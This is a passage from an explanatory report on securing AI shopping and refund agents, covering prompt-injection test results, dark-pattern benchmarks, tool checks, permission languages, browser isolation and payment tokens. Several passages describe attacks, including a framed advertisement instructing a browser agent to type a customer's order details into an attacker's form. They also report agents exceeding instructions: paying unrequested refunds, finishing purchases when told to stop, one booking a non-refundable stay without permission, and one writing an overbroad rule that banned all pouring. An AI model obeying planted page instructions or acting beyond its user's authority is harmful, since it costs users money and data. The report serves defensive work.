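An average success rate also doesn't show how successful attacks are distributed across scenarios. In the browser test without safeguards, 3.7% of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48. All of them were in 11 scenarios, and more than 40% of the attempts in those scenarios worked. About 12 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, spread over 9 scenarios. Opus 5 had about four times as many successful attacks as Sonnet 5, but in almost the same number of scenarios. A deployer needs both counts and a list of the scenarios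 where attacks succeeded.

### What no successes in 129 scenarios supports

With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted all ten prompt injection attempts in each of the 129 browser scenarios. These safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, scan incoming content and check the agent's actions before they take effect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result a big deal but noted that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

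Finding no failures in 129 scenarios is consistent with a weakness in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, by the 3/n rule. The 1,290 attempts don't lower that limit much, because they repeat the same scenarios. The limit also doesn't apply to the different scenarios that attackers will choose.

How much the zero means also depends on whether the testers could practise against auto mode, which Anthropic doesn't say. If they designed their attacks only to beat the model, the result shows that auto mode stops attacks that weren't designed for it. An attacker who had studied auto mode might get further. MUZZLE showed a similar difference between templates and attacks fitted to the target.

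Other models with the same kind of protection had low failure rates. Opus 4.8 failed in one of the 129 scenarios, and Fable 5 failed against 0.3% of attacks in the August results. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

The zero is good evidence that Opus 5 with auto mode resists the attacks professional testers had found by mid-2026, and that it is much safer than the model alone. The result does not apply to a shop that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5, which should use the 3.7% as its baseline and measure what its own safeguards add.

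### Pages that manipulate shoppers

A page can also mislead an agent without hidden instructions. Dark patterns are page elements that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as false urgency, extras added to the basket and fees that appear at the last step. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer agencies in other countries, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined. A browser agent is therefore much more likely to encounter a dark pattern than a planted instruction, although each one usually causes a smaller loss.

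*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested five agents in a simulated shop. The researchers wrote 45 tasks, such as buying a product in a given size and colour. Each run began on normal pages, and at a set moment their software, WebDecept, changed what the agent saw. It might show a pop-up offering a limited-time discount, add a donation to the basket or raise the total by 20%. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the agent clicked the deceptive element, or if it went on to pay an inflated price or pay for something the user hadn't requested.

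Each agent attempted every combination of task and pattern under two prompts. The first contained only a warning that websites might not be trustworthy. The second contained detailed rules, such as checking before payment that the basket held only the requested items and that the total added up. The table shows the lowest and highest failure rates among the five agents, counting only runs in which the agent reached the deception.

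| Pattern | With a short warning | With detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | 0% | 0% |
| Banner written for the user's task | 0–47% | 0–7% |
| Pop-up | 0–100% | 0–41% |
| Pop-up written for the user's task | 2–100% | 0–89% |
| Item added to the basket | 100% | 11–27% |
| Total price raised by 20% | 100% | 75–100% |
| Link that leads to another site | 100% | 84–100% |

The agents differed most over pop-ups. GPT-5.1 almost never clicked on one, whether it advertised a discount, a required update or a fix for an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on every pop-up written for its task when it had only the short warning, and on 89% of them with the detailed rules. But GPT-5.1 paid the inflated total every time it reached the checkout, even with a rule to compare the total with the items. It failed less often when the researchers raised the total by 50% or 100% instead of 20%.

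These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) reports that an undefended agent still fell for the deception in 37.5% of cases on the same benchmark. On TrickyArena, which also covers news, streaming and health sites, the agent's failure rate was 29.5% on pages with one dark pattern and 54.4% on pages with several. The two groups used different cases, so the number of dark patterns may not explain the whole increase. Still, real shops often combine dark patterns, so testing them one at a time may miss the cases where agents do worst.

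### Measuring the harm and the cost of caution

An ordinary success score can hide this kind of harm. GPT-5.1 with the short warning completed 59% of the tasks with a raised price, its best result for any pattern, but it overpaid in every one. The benchmark's standard grader passed the completed runs because the user got the right product. A test for a shopping agent should therefore check the whole final record, including the basket, the price paid and any subscription, as the grinder test does.

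Stricter rules can also stop an agent from doing its job. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the detailed rules, its failure rate on baskets with an added item fell from 100% to 11%, but the share of those tasks it completed fell from 53% to 9%. In some runs it removed the unwanted item and finished the purchase, although the prompt told it to stop when it found a problem. Most customers would want the agent to do this, but the researchers were uneasy because an agent that repairs problems by itself may hide others from the user. A deployer can avoid the conflict with a rule that lets the agent remove unrequested items as long as it reports them.

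In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a defence instead of relying on a prompt and tested it on 1,407 scenarios. The defence made agents 53.8% less susceptible to deceptive elements without lowering their task performance. At that rate, an agent that used to fall for 30 deceptions in 100 would still fall for about 14.

To find out whether a dark pattern caused a failure, the tester needs the same page without the pattern. *DECEPTICON* (2025), another benchmark of dark patterns, includes such control pages. An agent that buys an unwanted warranty on both versions has misunderstood the task, but if it buys the warranty only when the page preselects it, the preselection caused the failure. Every task in the benchmark can also be completed without falling for a dark pattern.

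The same comparison can show whether a product's position or wording affects what an agent buys. Suppose a customer asks for a good coffee grinder under $70 and eight products qualify. The tester runs the task many times, shuffling the order at random but keeping the prices, ratings and descriptions the same. If the agent chooses on merit, it should buy the product listed first in about one run in eight. If it buys that product far more often, position is influencing the choice. To test wording, the tester can add a label such as "only 2 left" to one grinder in a random half of the runs and compare how often the agent buys it with and without the label.

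These results are harder to interpret than an unwanted donation. If the user asked for the cheapest grinder, the tester can mark every other choice as wrong, but if the user asked for a good one, no single purchase is a clear mistake and the effect appears only across many runs. The label may even be true, and a customer in a hurry might then want the agent to consider it. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which information should affect the choice, and then vary only information that shouldn't.

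## Restricting the tools of a company's own agent

A company chooses its own agent's tools, so it can limit how much damage a bad tool call does.

### Fewer powers, and a check on every call

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two principles of computer security that cover much of this work. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority" (quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*).

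To follow the first principle, the shop can have its look-up tool return an order's items, price and delivery date but not the customer's phone number. The refund tool needs an order number and an amount but no card number, because the money always goes back to the card used to pay. To follow the second, the shop has to put a check on every way the agent can move money. If the agent had a general tool for sending commands to the database, it could record a refund without calling the refund tool.

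Narrow tools can reduce rule-breaking even without added checks. Hong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 300 tasks for an assistant that works with medical records, counting violations of rules that code could have enforced. With two general tools for sending web requests, the model broke at least one of these rules in 39% of tasks. With eight tools, each for one kind of request, it did so in 23%, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (59% instead of 64%).

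Restricting an agent too much can keep it from doing its job. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran agents on DTap, a benchmark of attacks, and let them only read the customer's own records and public data. This reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require a change, completion stayed at about 75%. Read-only access therefore suits an agent that answers questions, but a refund agent has to move money, so the shop must specify which refunds to allow.

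### Six kinds of rule-based check

Hong and colleagues divide the checks that code can make into six kinds. The table gives their airline examples, slightly simplified, and equivalents for the refund agent.

| Check | Airline agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the call | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the user | Refund an order only if it belongs to the signed-in customer |
| Fixing the format | Reject any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user | Reject a refund call whose amount is "all of it" |
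| Fixing the order of calls | Block all other tools until the login tool has succeeded | Block the refund tool until the agent has looked up the order |
| Controlling information flow | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent | Remove other customers' names from delivery notes before the model reads them |
| Confirmation triggered by code | Make the user confirm every cancellation in a fixed step | Show the order and amount, and wait for the customer to press a button |
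| Set response text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation | Send "We have refunded $64 to your card", with the sum taken from the payment record |

Validation compares the agent's call with the shop's records, so it can catch a mistake such as entering order 4417 instead of 4471. A format check would accept either one, because both are valid numbers. To enforce the sequence of calls, the software must also record what the agent has already done.

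Information flow is the hardest to control because information can travel indirectly. If the model reads a note about a neighbour's stolen parcel and then refuses a refund, the refusal may reveal something about the note even though the model quoted none of it.

If code triggers the request for confirmation, the request goes out even when the model skips that step. A prewritten message ensures that the customer gets one accurate statement about her refund, but the model can still send her a false one unless the harness also stops it from writing about refunds.

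### The refund tool, line by line

The following pseudocode puts the shop's refund rules into the tool. The model supplies only the order number and the amount.

```
refund(order_number, amount):
    customer = account signed in to this session  (from the login system)
    order    = record for order_number            (from the database)
    total    = refunds paid or pending on this order + amount

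    OWNER:    if the order does not belong to customer
                  refuse: "This order is not on the customer's account."

    STATUS:   if the order did not arrive within the last 30 days
                  refuse: "This order is outside the refund period."

    AMOUNT:   if amount is zero or less, or total exceeds the price paid
                  refuse: "Refunds can't exceed the price paid."

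APPROVAL: if total exceeds $50, and there is no unused clerk
              approval for this order and amount
                  send the request to a clerk
                  refuse: "A clerk must approve this refund first."

    mark any approval as used
    record the refund as pending
    pay amount to the card that paid for the order
    record the result
```

The $64 refund for the broken grinder passes the first three checks and goes to a clerk. Once the clerk approves it, the harness repeats the call and the tool pays the refund. A refund of $640 fails the amount check, and a refund on order 4471 fails the owner check unless the customer placed that order too. If the agent tries two refunds of $32, the tool pays the first and sends the second to a clerk, because that one brings the total to $64.

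The owner check works only if the customer's identity comes from the login system. In Hong and colleagues' version of the airline's cancellation tool, the model supplies the user's ID, and the code compares it with the owner's ID on the ticket. A model that copied the ID from the ticket record would pass the check for any ticket.

Each approval covers one order and one amount, and the tool accepts it only once. Sankar and colleagues similarly tie each customer confirmation to a single action, so consent to one change can't authorize another. They also record each action before it runs. In the refund tool, this means the pending $64 already counts towards the total, so the tool refuses if the payment service doesn't respond and the agent calls again. The tool must also process calls for the same order one at a time, or two simultaneous calls could both read a total of zero. If a record is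 missing or unreadable, the tool should refuse rather than skip the check.

If the agent learns that the limit is $50, the code still lets it refund $50 of the $64 without asking anyone. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result in a test where an operator asked for a $1,200 refund, which was over the limit. With no limit in the tool, agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With a limit, agents on two of the models still paid an unrequested $500 in nine trials. To prevent this, the refund tool could reject any partial refund that the customer has not accepted on screen.

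### How many rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues examined each rule in the policies of three benchmarks to see whether any of the six checks could enforce it. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%.

| Benchmark | Rules | Enforceable by code | Share of those that call validation alone could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench, in-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 | 65% |
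| MedAgentBench, medical records | 57 | 34 | 47% |

Simple checks (validation, format, confirmation and set texts) were enough for 88 of the 93 (95%). The other five, all for medical records, required control over the order of tool calls or the flow of information. A shop can therefore implement most of its restrictions with ordinary if-statements.

The 74% figure gives every rule equal weight regardless of potential harm, so a rule about a car's fog lights would count as much as one about paying a stranger. The researchers also judged enforceability themselves, and a language model wrote the medical rules. Somebody may also have to supply facts before code can enforce a rule. For medical records, the researchers built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

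Tools often lack even easy checks. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline policy in τ²-bench includes two warnings that the booking software does not check the airline's cancellation rules. Hong and colleagues found that an agent could cancel a flight that had already taken place.

### The effect on completed tasks

In Hong and colleagues' airline experiment, checks cut the share of runs with a breach from 52% to zero for GPT-4o and from 20% to zero for GPT-5. Hong and colleagues also counted how many of the 50 tasks each agent completed, which bears on the common objection that checks make an agent safer but less useful.

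GPT-4o completed 48% of tasks with the checks and 36% without them, while GPT-5 completed 70% with them and 68% without. There were 50 tasks, so the gains were six tasks and one task, and neither is statistically significant. In the car benchmark, the checks raised GPT-5's completion rate from 59% to 72% of 100 tasks, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that refusing an action and giving the reason stops the agent from finishing with the wrong result and helps it find a permitted alternative.

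The airline experiment is too small to rule out a moderate loss, and both models are now old. The researchers counted only breaches of enforceable rules, so a run in which the agent lied to the customer could still count as safe. But they also counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply a value that a check needed, so some of the 52% may have done no harm.

Sankar and colleagues ran a larger test, with 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks and five newer but fairly small Qwen models. Without checks, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. With checks that refused tool calls without giving a reason, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. When the refusal named the broken rule and added a hint, they completed 70.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The largest model lost 6.5 points even with the hints, though each task ran only once.

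The checks therefore seem to have a small downside for some agents, and good refusal messages may reduce it. When the messages included reasons and hints, agents met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the blocked actions, compared with 5.5% when the messages didn't. Agents also made fewer blocked calls with reasons and hints (719 instead of 983).

Forbidden calls were much rarer in this test than in Hong and colleagues' experiment, partly because Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that went through and changed a record. Without checks, at least 28 of 1,390 runs (2%) included a forbidden call.

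### Rules that code cannot enforce

Most of the 33 rules that code could not enforce concern what the agent says or how it interprets the customer:

- **Tone.** A medical assistant must stay neutral.
- **Truthfulness.** An airline agent may give only information that came from the user or a tool. Code can compare a stated refund with the payment record, but it can't check every sentence.
- **Judgment.** The airline policy bans "subjective recommendations or comments", as *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) quotes it. Code can't decide whether "the morning flight is more relaxed" is one.
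- **The customer's meaning.** Code can't tell whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation, as the airline policy requires.

The checks also can't enforce some rules about the order of a conversation. For example, the airline agent must ask for the customer's details before asking about the trip, but both questions are plain text, so there is no tool call to block. The airline could give the two stages to separate agents, but it would have to redesign the system.

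These gaps allow attacks as well as mistakes. Attacks on Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel agents in which the harm was in the text of the reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the checks and 30.2% with them. A shop needs people or a model-based check to catch harmful messages.

A design change can make a rule enforceable by a program. The airline agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. *PolicyGuard* (2026) classifies this rule as dependent on the dialogue, because a program would have to decide whether "sounds fine, I suppose" means yes. If the customer presses a button instead, the program can check for consent without interpreting the customer's words.

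The shop can also replace a vague rule with a stricter one. Suppose its policy is to offer a goodwill credit to customers who have had serious trouble. Code can't measure trouble, but it can enforce "one credit of $10 per order, only if the carrier delivered it more than five days late". Under the new rule, a customer whose grinder arrived on time but broken, twice in a row, gets no credit, while a customer who barely noticed a long delay does. The shop can send exceptions to a clerk, which takes staff time. In Sankar and colleagues' test, two rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and they accounted for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls.

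### Languages for agent permissions

A company with a few tools can write the checks directly into them, but one with dozens of tools, or with tools it can't modify, may prefer to keep its rules in one place. Researchers have designed languages for writing these rules, and software checks each call against them before the tool runs.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules that allow or forbid a tool according to the values in the call. In slightly simplified notation, the $50 limit would be:

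```
allow  refund when amount ≤ 50
forbid refund when amount > 50,
       fallback return "A clerk must approve this refund."
```

Forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. These rules check each call separately, so they would allow two refunds of $32. They also can't take a clerk's approval into account, so the shop would have to pay approved refunds by another route.

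Progent can also have a language model write rules for each task. If a user asks for a summary of her email, the model might allow the agent to read messages but not send them. When the model proposes a rule change during the task, a solver program checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones blocked. If they would, Progent asks for approval. Otherwise, it applies the change automatically. Attacks on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, succeeded 1.0% of the time with Progent and 39.9% without it, even though every request for wider permissions was approved in the test. This approach suits assistants with open-ended tasks. A refund agent does the same job every day, so the shop can write fixed rules itself instead of having a model write them.

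In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) build each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger refund
check   total_refunds_exceed_50
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The shop writes the condition as a function in ordinary code, so the condition can add up earlier refunds. The response is to ask the agent's user for permission, but that user is the customer here, so the shop would have to send the question to a clerk instead. Another possible response is to have the model reconsider its plan, but the outcome then depends on the model again.

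Progent and AgentSpec differ most in how they treat a tool that the shop forgot to write rules for. Progent blocks it, so the shop will probably notice the missing rules in testing when a refund fails. With AgentSpec, the shop may notice them only after a loss, because the tool still runs. The table also includes LeanGuard, which Sankar and colleagues built.

| | Progent | AgentSpec | LeanGuard |
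|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule can read | Values in the current call | The user's request and the agent's steps so far | The call, the database and earlier events |
| If no rule applies | Blocks the call | Lets it run | Blocks the call |
| Possible responses | Stop, ask a person, return a message | Stop, ask the user, run a set action, have the model reconsider | Refuse, with or without a reason |

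Checking the rules adds little delay. Evaluating AgentSpec's conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which tested another rule language on τ²-bench's airline tasks, measured a median of less than a millisecond.

The evidence for AgentSpec comes from agents that write code, control household robots or drive cars, so we can infer little from it about refunds. It also shows that rules written by a model can be too broad. OpenAI's o1, told to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant.

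### Wrong rules and permitted steps

A tool enforces its coded rules reliably even when they are wrong. If the programmer counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, the tool will refuse every customer whose parcel took a month to arrive, and the agent will explain each refusal. The shop won't detect these errors if it measures breaches with the tool's own checks, because those checks use the same wrong date.

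LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, and the researchers proved that their software enforces the rules as written. The proof can't show that the rules match what the business meant. In the DTap tests, the rules for the medical agent blocked patient registration itself. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules. The shop should have someone other than the programmer write test cases from the original policy, including refunds that the tool should pay.

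Permitted calls can add up to a forbidden result, as with the two refunds of $32. A tool that checks each call separately would refund a $196 espresso machine in four parts of $49 without involving a clerk. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, and exceeds the daily limit by spending $270. A more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't help, because no single purchase breaks the rule. The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

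A later step can also invalidate an earlier check. In another example from the paper, an insurer refers applicants with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The agent checks a file showing $210,000 and approves it for an automatic quote. A second document then raises the total to $285,000, but nothing repeats the check. The same could happen in the shop if the agent refunds $64 for the grinder and another tool then applies a late $10 discount to the order. Every tool that changes the price or pays the customer has to repeat the amount check.

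The refund tool adds up refunds by order, so it sends the second $49 refund for the espresso machine to a clerk. But a customer with four orders could still get $49 back on each. The shop can add a monthly limit per customer that covers both refunds and store credit. However, as Kurady and colleagues note, a total is wrong if one person's actions are spread over several accounts. The limit would also send an honest customer to a clerk if four of her parcels were damaged in the same van.

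## Restricting a browser agent's sites, logins and payments

A browser agent is harder to restrict than the shop's refund agent because it has general tools, it works inside the user's signed-in accounts, and no developer has listed its permitted actions in advance. Its limits therefore have to go into the browser, the requests it sends, the payment card or the website.

### How an agent can carry data between sites

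Browsers already keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing content from another. If a user has her bank and a malicious site open in two tabs, the malicious site can't read the bank's page or the cookies that keep her signed in. The policy also covers frames, which are pages embedded in other pages. Many shops show advertisements in frames, and the advertiser's code can't read the order details on the surrounding page.

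An agent can defeat this policy because it may read and type wherever the user can. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe an attack that could work like this on a shop's order page:

1. The page includes a malicious advertisement in a frame.
2. The customer asks her agent to summarize the page.
3. The agent reads the order details and the advertisement, which contains an instruction to type the summary into a form in the frame.
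4. The agent obeys, and the form sends her details to the attacker.

The attacker's code never reads the shop's page, so the browser has nothing to block. The customer's only protection is the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026, one of them in two modes. The table gives their main results.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types when the user asks | Typed when the page asked |
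|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if signed in | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot, Brave Leo, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The researchers carried out the theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, both from the frame and from the page around it. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Claude, Gemini and Comet refused to follow the page's instructions, but the researchers tried only simple instructions and expect that better ones could work. The study shows that four agents had the access an attacker would need, but not how often an attack would succeed. The products may have changed since.

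An agent that remembers pages can mislead its user even without a prompt injection. Comet correctly listed animals that the researchers had mentioned on several test pages. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site, the agent might later have given the user the fake site's phone number as the bank's.

Firefox had the strictest design. Its model received the page's text, without any frames, only when the user pressed a button. That prevents the theft, but such an agent can't buy anything. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers until their makers develop safer designs.

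### Limits on sites and logins

Google published its design for Chrome's agent in December 2025. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) says the main new threat is prompt injection, which can come from sources such as embedded frames and user reviews. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, each task gets a list of sites that the agent may only read and a list of sites where it may also act, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets.

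Suppose a customer asks the agent to buy headphones. Chrome might let it read two review sites and act only on the shop's site. An instruction planted in a review could not make the agent send an email from her account, because the agent could neither read nor act on her email site. The instruction could still make the agent order the wrong product from the shop.

How well the lists protect users depends on how sites are chosen for them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant to a task, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision. In their tests, run less than two months after the announcement, Gemini still read frames from other sites. Either the limits did not yet apply there, or Chrome counted the frames as part of the task.

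Chrome also requires the user's approval before the agent opens banking or medical sites, according to AiNews' *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails*. Anthropic completely blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks. With a complete block, the user doesn't have to review each visit, but the agent can't do legitimate tasks on those sites.

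Makers can also hide passwords from the agent. Meta says Muse puts passwords in secure storage and uses them without seeing them, as Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports. If the storage releases a password only to the site it belongs to, a fake login page can't trick the agent into revealing it. But once the agent has signed in, it can do whatever the account allows.

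A user can limit the damage herself by giving the agent a separate browser profile that is signed in only to the shop. If the agent were then told to read her email, it would reach a login page. An attacker who controlled the agent could still misuse the addresses, past orders and saved cards in her shop account.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

Meng and colleagues designed ceLLMate to set finer limits than a list of sites can. Rules about clicks would be of little use, since a click's effect depends on the page. When they blocked an agent's navigation tool from going directly to a site, the agent still reached it by finding it through a search engine and clicking on the result.

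Pressing the order button sends a request to the shop's server, however the agent reached the button. ceLLMate checks that request before it leaves the browser. To do this, it needs an agent sitemap, a list that the website publishes to match requests with actions. The table shows how this could work for headphones on Amazon.

| Request | Name in the sitemap | Rule for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
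| Change the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| Submit the order | PlaceOrder | Allow once, if the total is $150 or less |

In ceLLMate, the website or another trusted party writes a set of possible rules in advance. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the sites the task needs, then the smallest sufficient set of rules, and fills in values such as a $150 limit. The model sees only the task and the descriptions of the rules, so a malicious page can't influence its choice. The user confirms or edits the rules, which then stay fixed unless the user changes them. ceLLMate blocks requests to sites outside the task and grants no access if the user hasn't named a site. For example, "buy headphones under $150" would fail, but adding "on Amazon" would make it work.

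The one-order limit prevents an agent from placing several orders that each stay under $150. ceLLMate enforces it by counting matching requests, much as the refund tool adds up earlier refunds.

Meng and colleagues tested how well three models chose rules for 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. The models chose exactly the right set in at least 94% of tasks in each category. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in values for shopping tasks, getting 26 to 31 out of 32 correct. In one error, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. Users can correct such mistakes on the confirmation screen if they notice them.

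To test enforcement, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that did what a completely hijacked agent might do on GitLab, a site for software projects. The user's task required only reading and writing comments, but the scripts tried actions such as deleting projects and stealing access keys. ceLLMate blocked all 12, and it slowed page loading by 7% to 15%. This is good evidence that the limits hold even when the model has failed. However, every script needed a forbidden action, and an attack that used a permitted one, such as posting a harmful comment or ordering the wrong headphones, would not have been blocked. The researchers also did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with ceLLMate on.

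The harder problem is getting websites to publish sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, with 51 entries for GitLab. They argue that websites want to protect their users and already maintain similar files, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the design puts the burden on web developers. A retailer that doesn't want outside agents on its site has little reason to do the work.

### Fixing the plan before reading the page

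ceLLMate fixes the agent's permissions before the agent reads any web content, but the agent can still choose its steps freely within them. CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the steps as well. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns the values that the program asks for. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks each tool call against security rules.

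For the headphones, the program might look like this:

```
results = search the shop for "noise-cancelling headphones"
for each result:
    read the price and rating       (second model)
choice = highest rating with a price under 150
buy choice
```

CaMeL protects the sequence of actions more strongly than the accuracy of the values they use. If a review contains an instruction to email the customer's address to a stranger, the program won't do it, because it has no such step. But a false claim in the review could make the second model return the wrong rating, and the program would then buy the wrong pair.

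This makes the agent less flexible, because a program written beforehand may have no step for an unexpected pop-up or size request. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, against 84% for an undefended agent.

The loss would probably be larger for a browser agent. AgentDojo's tools do specific things, such as sending an email, while a planner that works in clicks has to anticipate the layout of pages it has never seen. Meng and colleagues describe a later design, by Foerster and colleagues, in which the plan includes steps to observe and verify the page before acting. An attacker can still change the page to steer the agent into a branch of the plan that the user didn't intend. A fake "out of stock" notice, for example, could send it to its second choice.

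### Cards and mandates for agents

All these designs let the agent place an order if the task calls for one. A spending limit on the payment itself can cap the cost even if every check in the browser fails, because another company enforces the limit.

A card token is a number that stands in for a customer's card number. The card network can match the token to the card, but a thief who steals the token doesn't learn the card number. Phone wallets already use tokens, and in April 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced versions for AI agents in Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. In September 2025, OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, published the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Its payment specification ties each token to one merchant and one checkout, with a maximum amount and an expiry time.

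Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, adds mandates, which are records of what the user has authorized. Each has a digital signature that shows who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. If the user is present, she signs the final cart, including its items and price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs instructions beforehand, which may include a price limit and a deadline. The shop and the bank can later compare the purchase with what she signed.

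A token limits how much money can move and to whom, while a mandate also records what the user wanted to buy. The mandate prevents a wrong purchase only if somebody checks the order against it before payment. Otherwise, it is useful mainly as evidence in a dispute.

Companies differ in how freely they let agents buy unattended. According to Infostart, a Hungarian news site, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping buys a product automatically when it reaches the user's chosen price. Google's Universal Cart watches prices but doesn't buy automatically. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, so far open only to US Pro subscribers, buys with the user's approval. Engadget reports that Muse pays with a single-use card from Link, Stripe's wallet.

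### Headphones under $150

Suppose the customer wants a new pair of Larch 3s, which cost $129. She doesn't want to pay more than $150 including tax and delivery, so her agent receives a token that works once, at one named shop, for up to $150, until midnight. The table shows how the token would handle nine mistakes.

| Mistake | Does the token stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders ten pairs for $1,290 | Yes | The total is above $150 |
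| It pays a fake copy of the shop | Yes | The merchant is wrong |
| It orders again because the confirmation page didn't load | Yes | The first order used up the token |
| It accepts a membership that renews every month | Only the renewals | The token works once |
| It buys the older Larch 2 for $149 | No | The token doesn't identify the product |
| It buys a refurbished Larch 3 for $99 | No | The token doesn't cover condition |
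| It accepts a $15 warranty, for a total of $144 | No | The total is below $150 |
| The shop adds an unexplained 10%, for a total of $141.90 | No | The total is below $150 |
| It sends the right pair to her old address | No | The token doesn't cover delivery |

The token blocks the most expensive mistakes, but it would always allow a $149 payment for the wrong model. A lower limit can prevent some of the smaller mistakes. For example, if the agent requests the token only after filling the cart, and the customer approves exactly $129, the payment fails if the shop adds a warranty or raises the total. The refund tool likewise ties a clerk's approval to one order and one amount.

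Catching the Larch 2 requires checking the product. The customer could read the final cart before she signs, though she may miss a one-digit difference. If her mandate includes the Larch 3's product code, a program can compare it with the code in the cart and refuse anything else. That works only when she knows which model she wants. If she had asked for "good noise-cancelling headphones", the Larch 2 at $149 might satisfy her instructions and still disappoint her.

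A purchase's other terms can matter as much as its price. Infostart also reports that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay for a Meta employee without permission. A price limit can't distinguish that booking from a refundable one at the same price. Google's 2025 specification lets the user require that a purchase be refundable, which would help if software can check the seller's terms.

The token also protects the customer only if the agent has no other way to pay. Many shops save a card in the customer's account, so the agent could press "Buy now" and charge that card without using the token. She should remove saved cards before the agent uses the account, and keep any store credit she wants to protect in a different account. Operator's $31.43 purchase of eggs would have passed any normal spending limit, so she also needs a rule about whether the agent may buy at all. That rule matters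 for refunds too, because card protection against unauthorized charges may not apply when she has let an agent spend.

### Rules that websites publish for agents

An agent that respects all its user's limits may still be unwelcome on a website. Websites have used a file called robots.txt since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone, but the file can't say which buttons an agent may press. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a similar file, agent-permissions.json, that can. A shop might publish these rules:

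```
click "Add to basket"          allowed, at most 10 times an hour
click "Place order"            allowed if a person confirms
click anything marked no-agent not allowed
```

The agent's software can check such rules before each click, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to follow them. The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as "Agents must not write product reviews", for rules that don't match any one button. These go into the model's prompt, and the model may ignore them. A hostile site could use them for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them as untrusted text. The file can also direct agents to an API, which is usually more reliable than clicking through pages.

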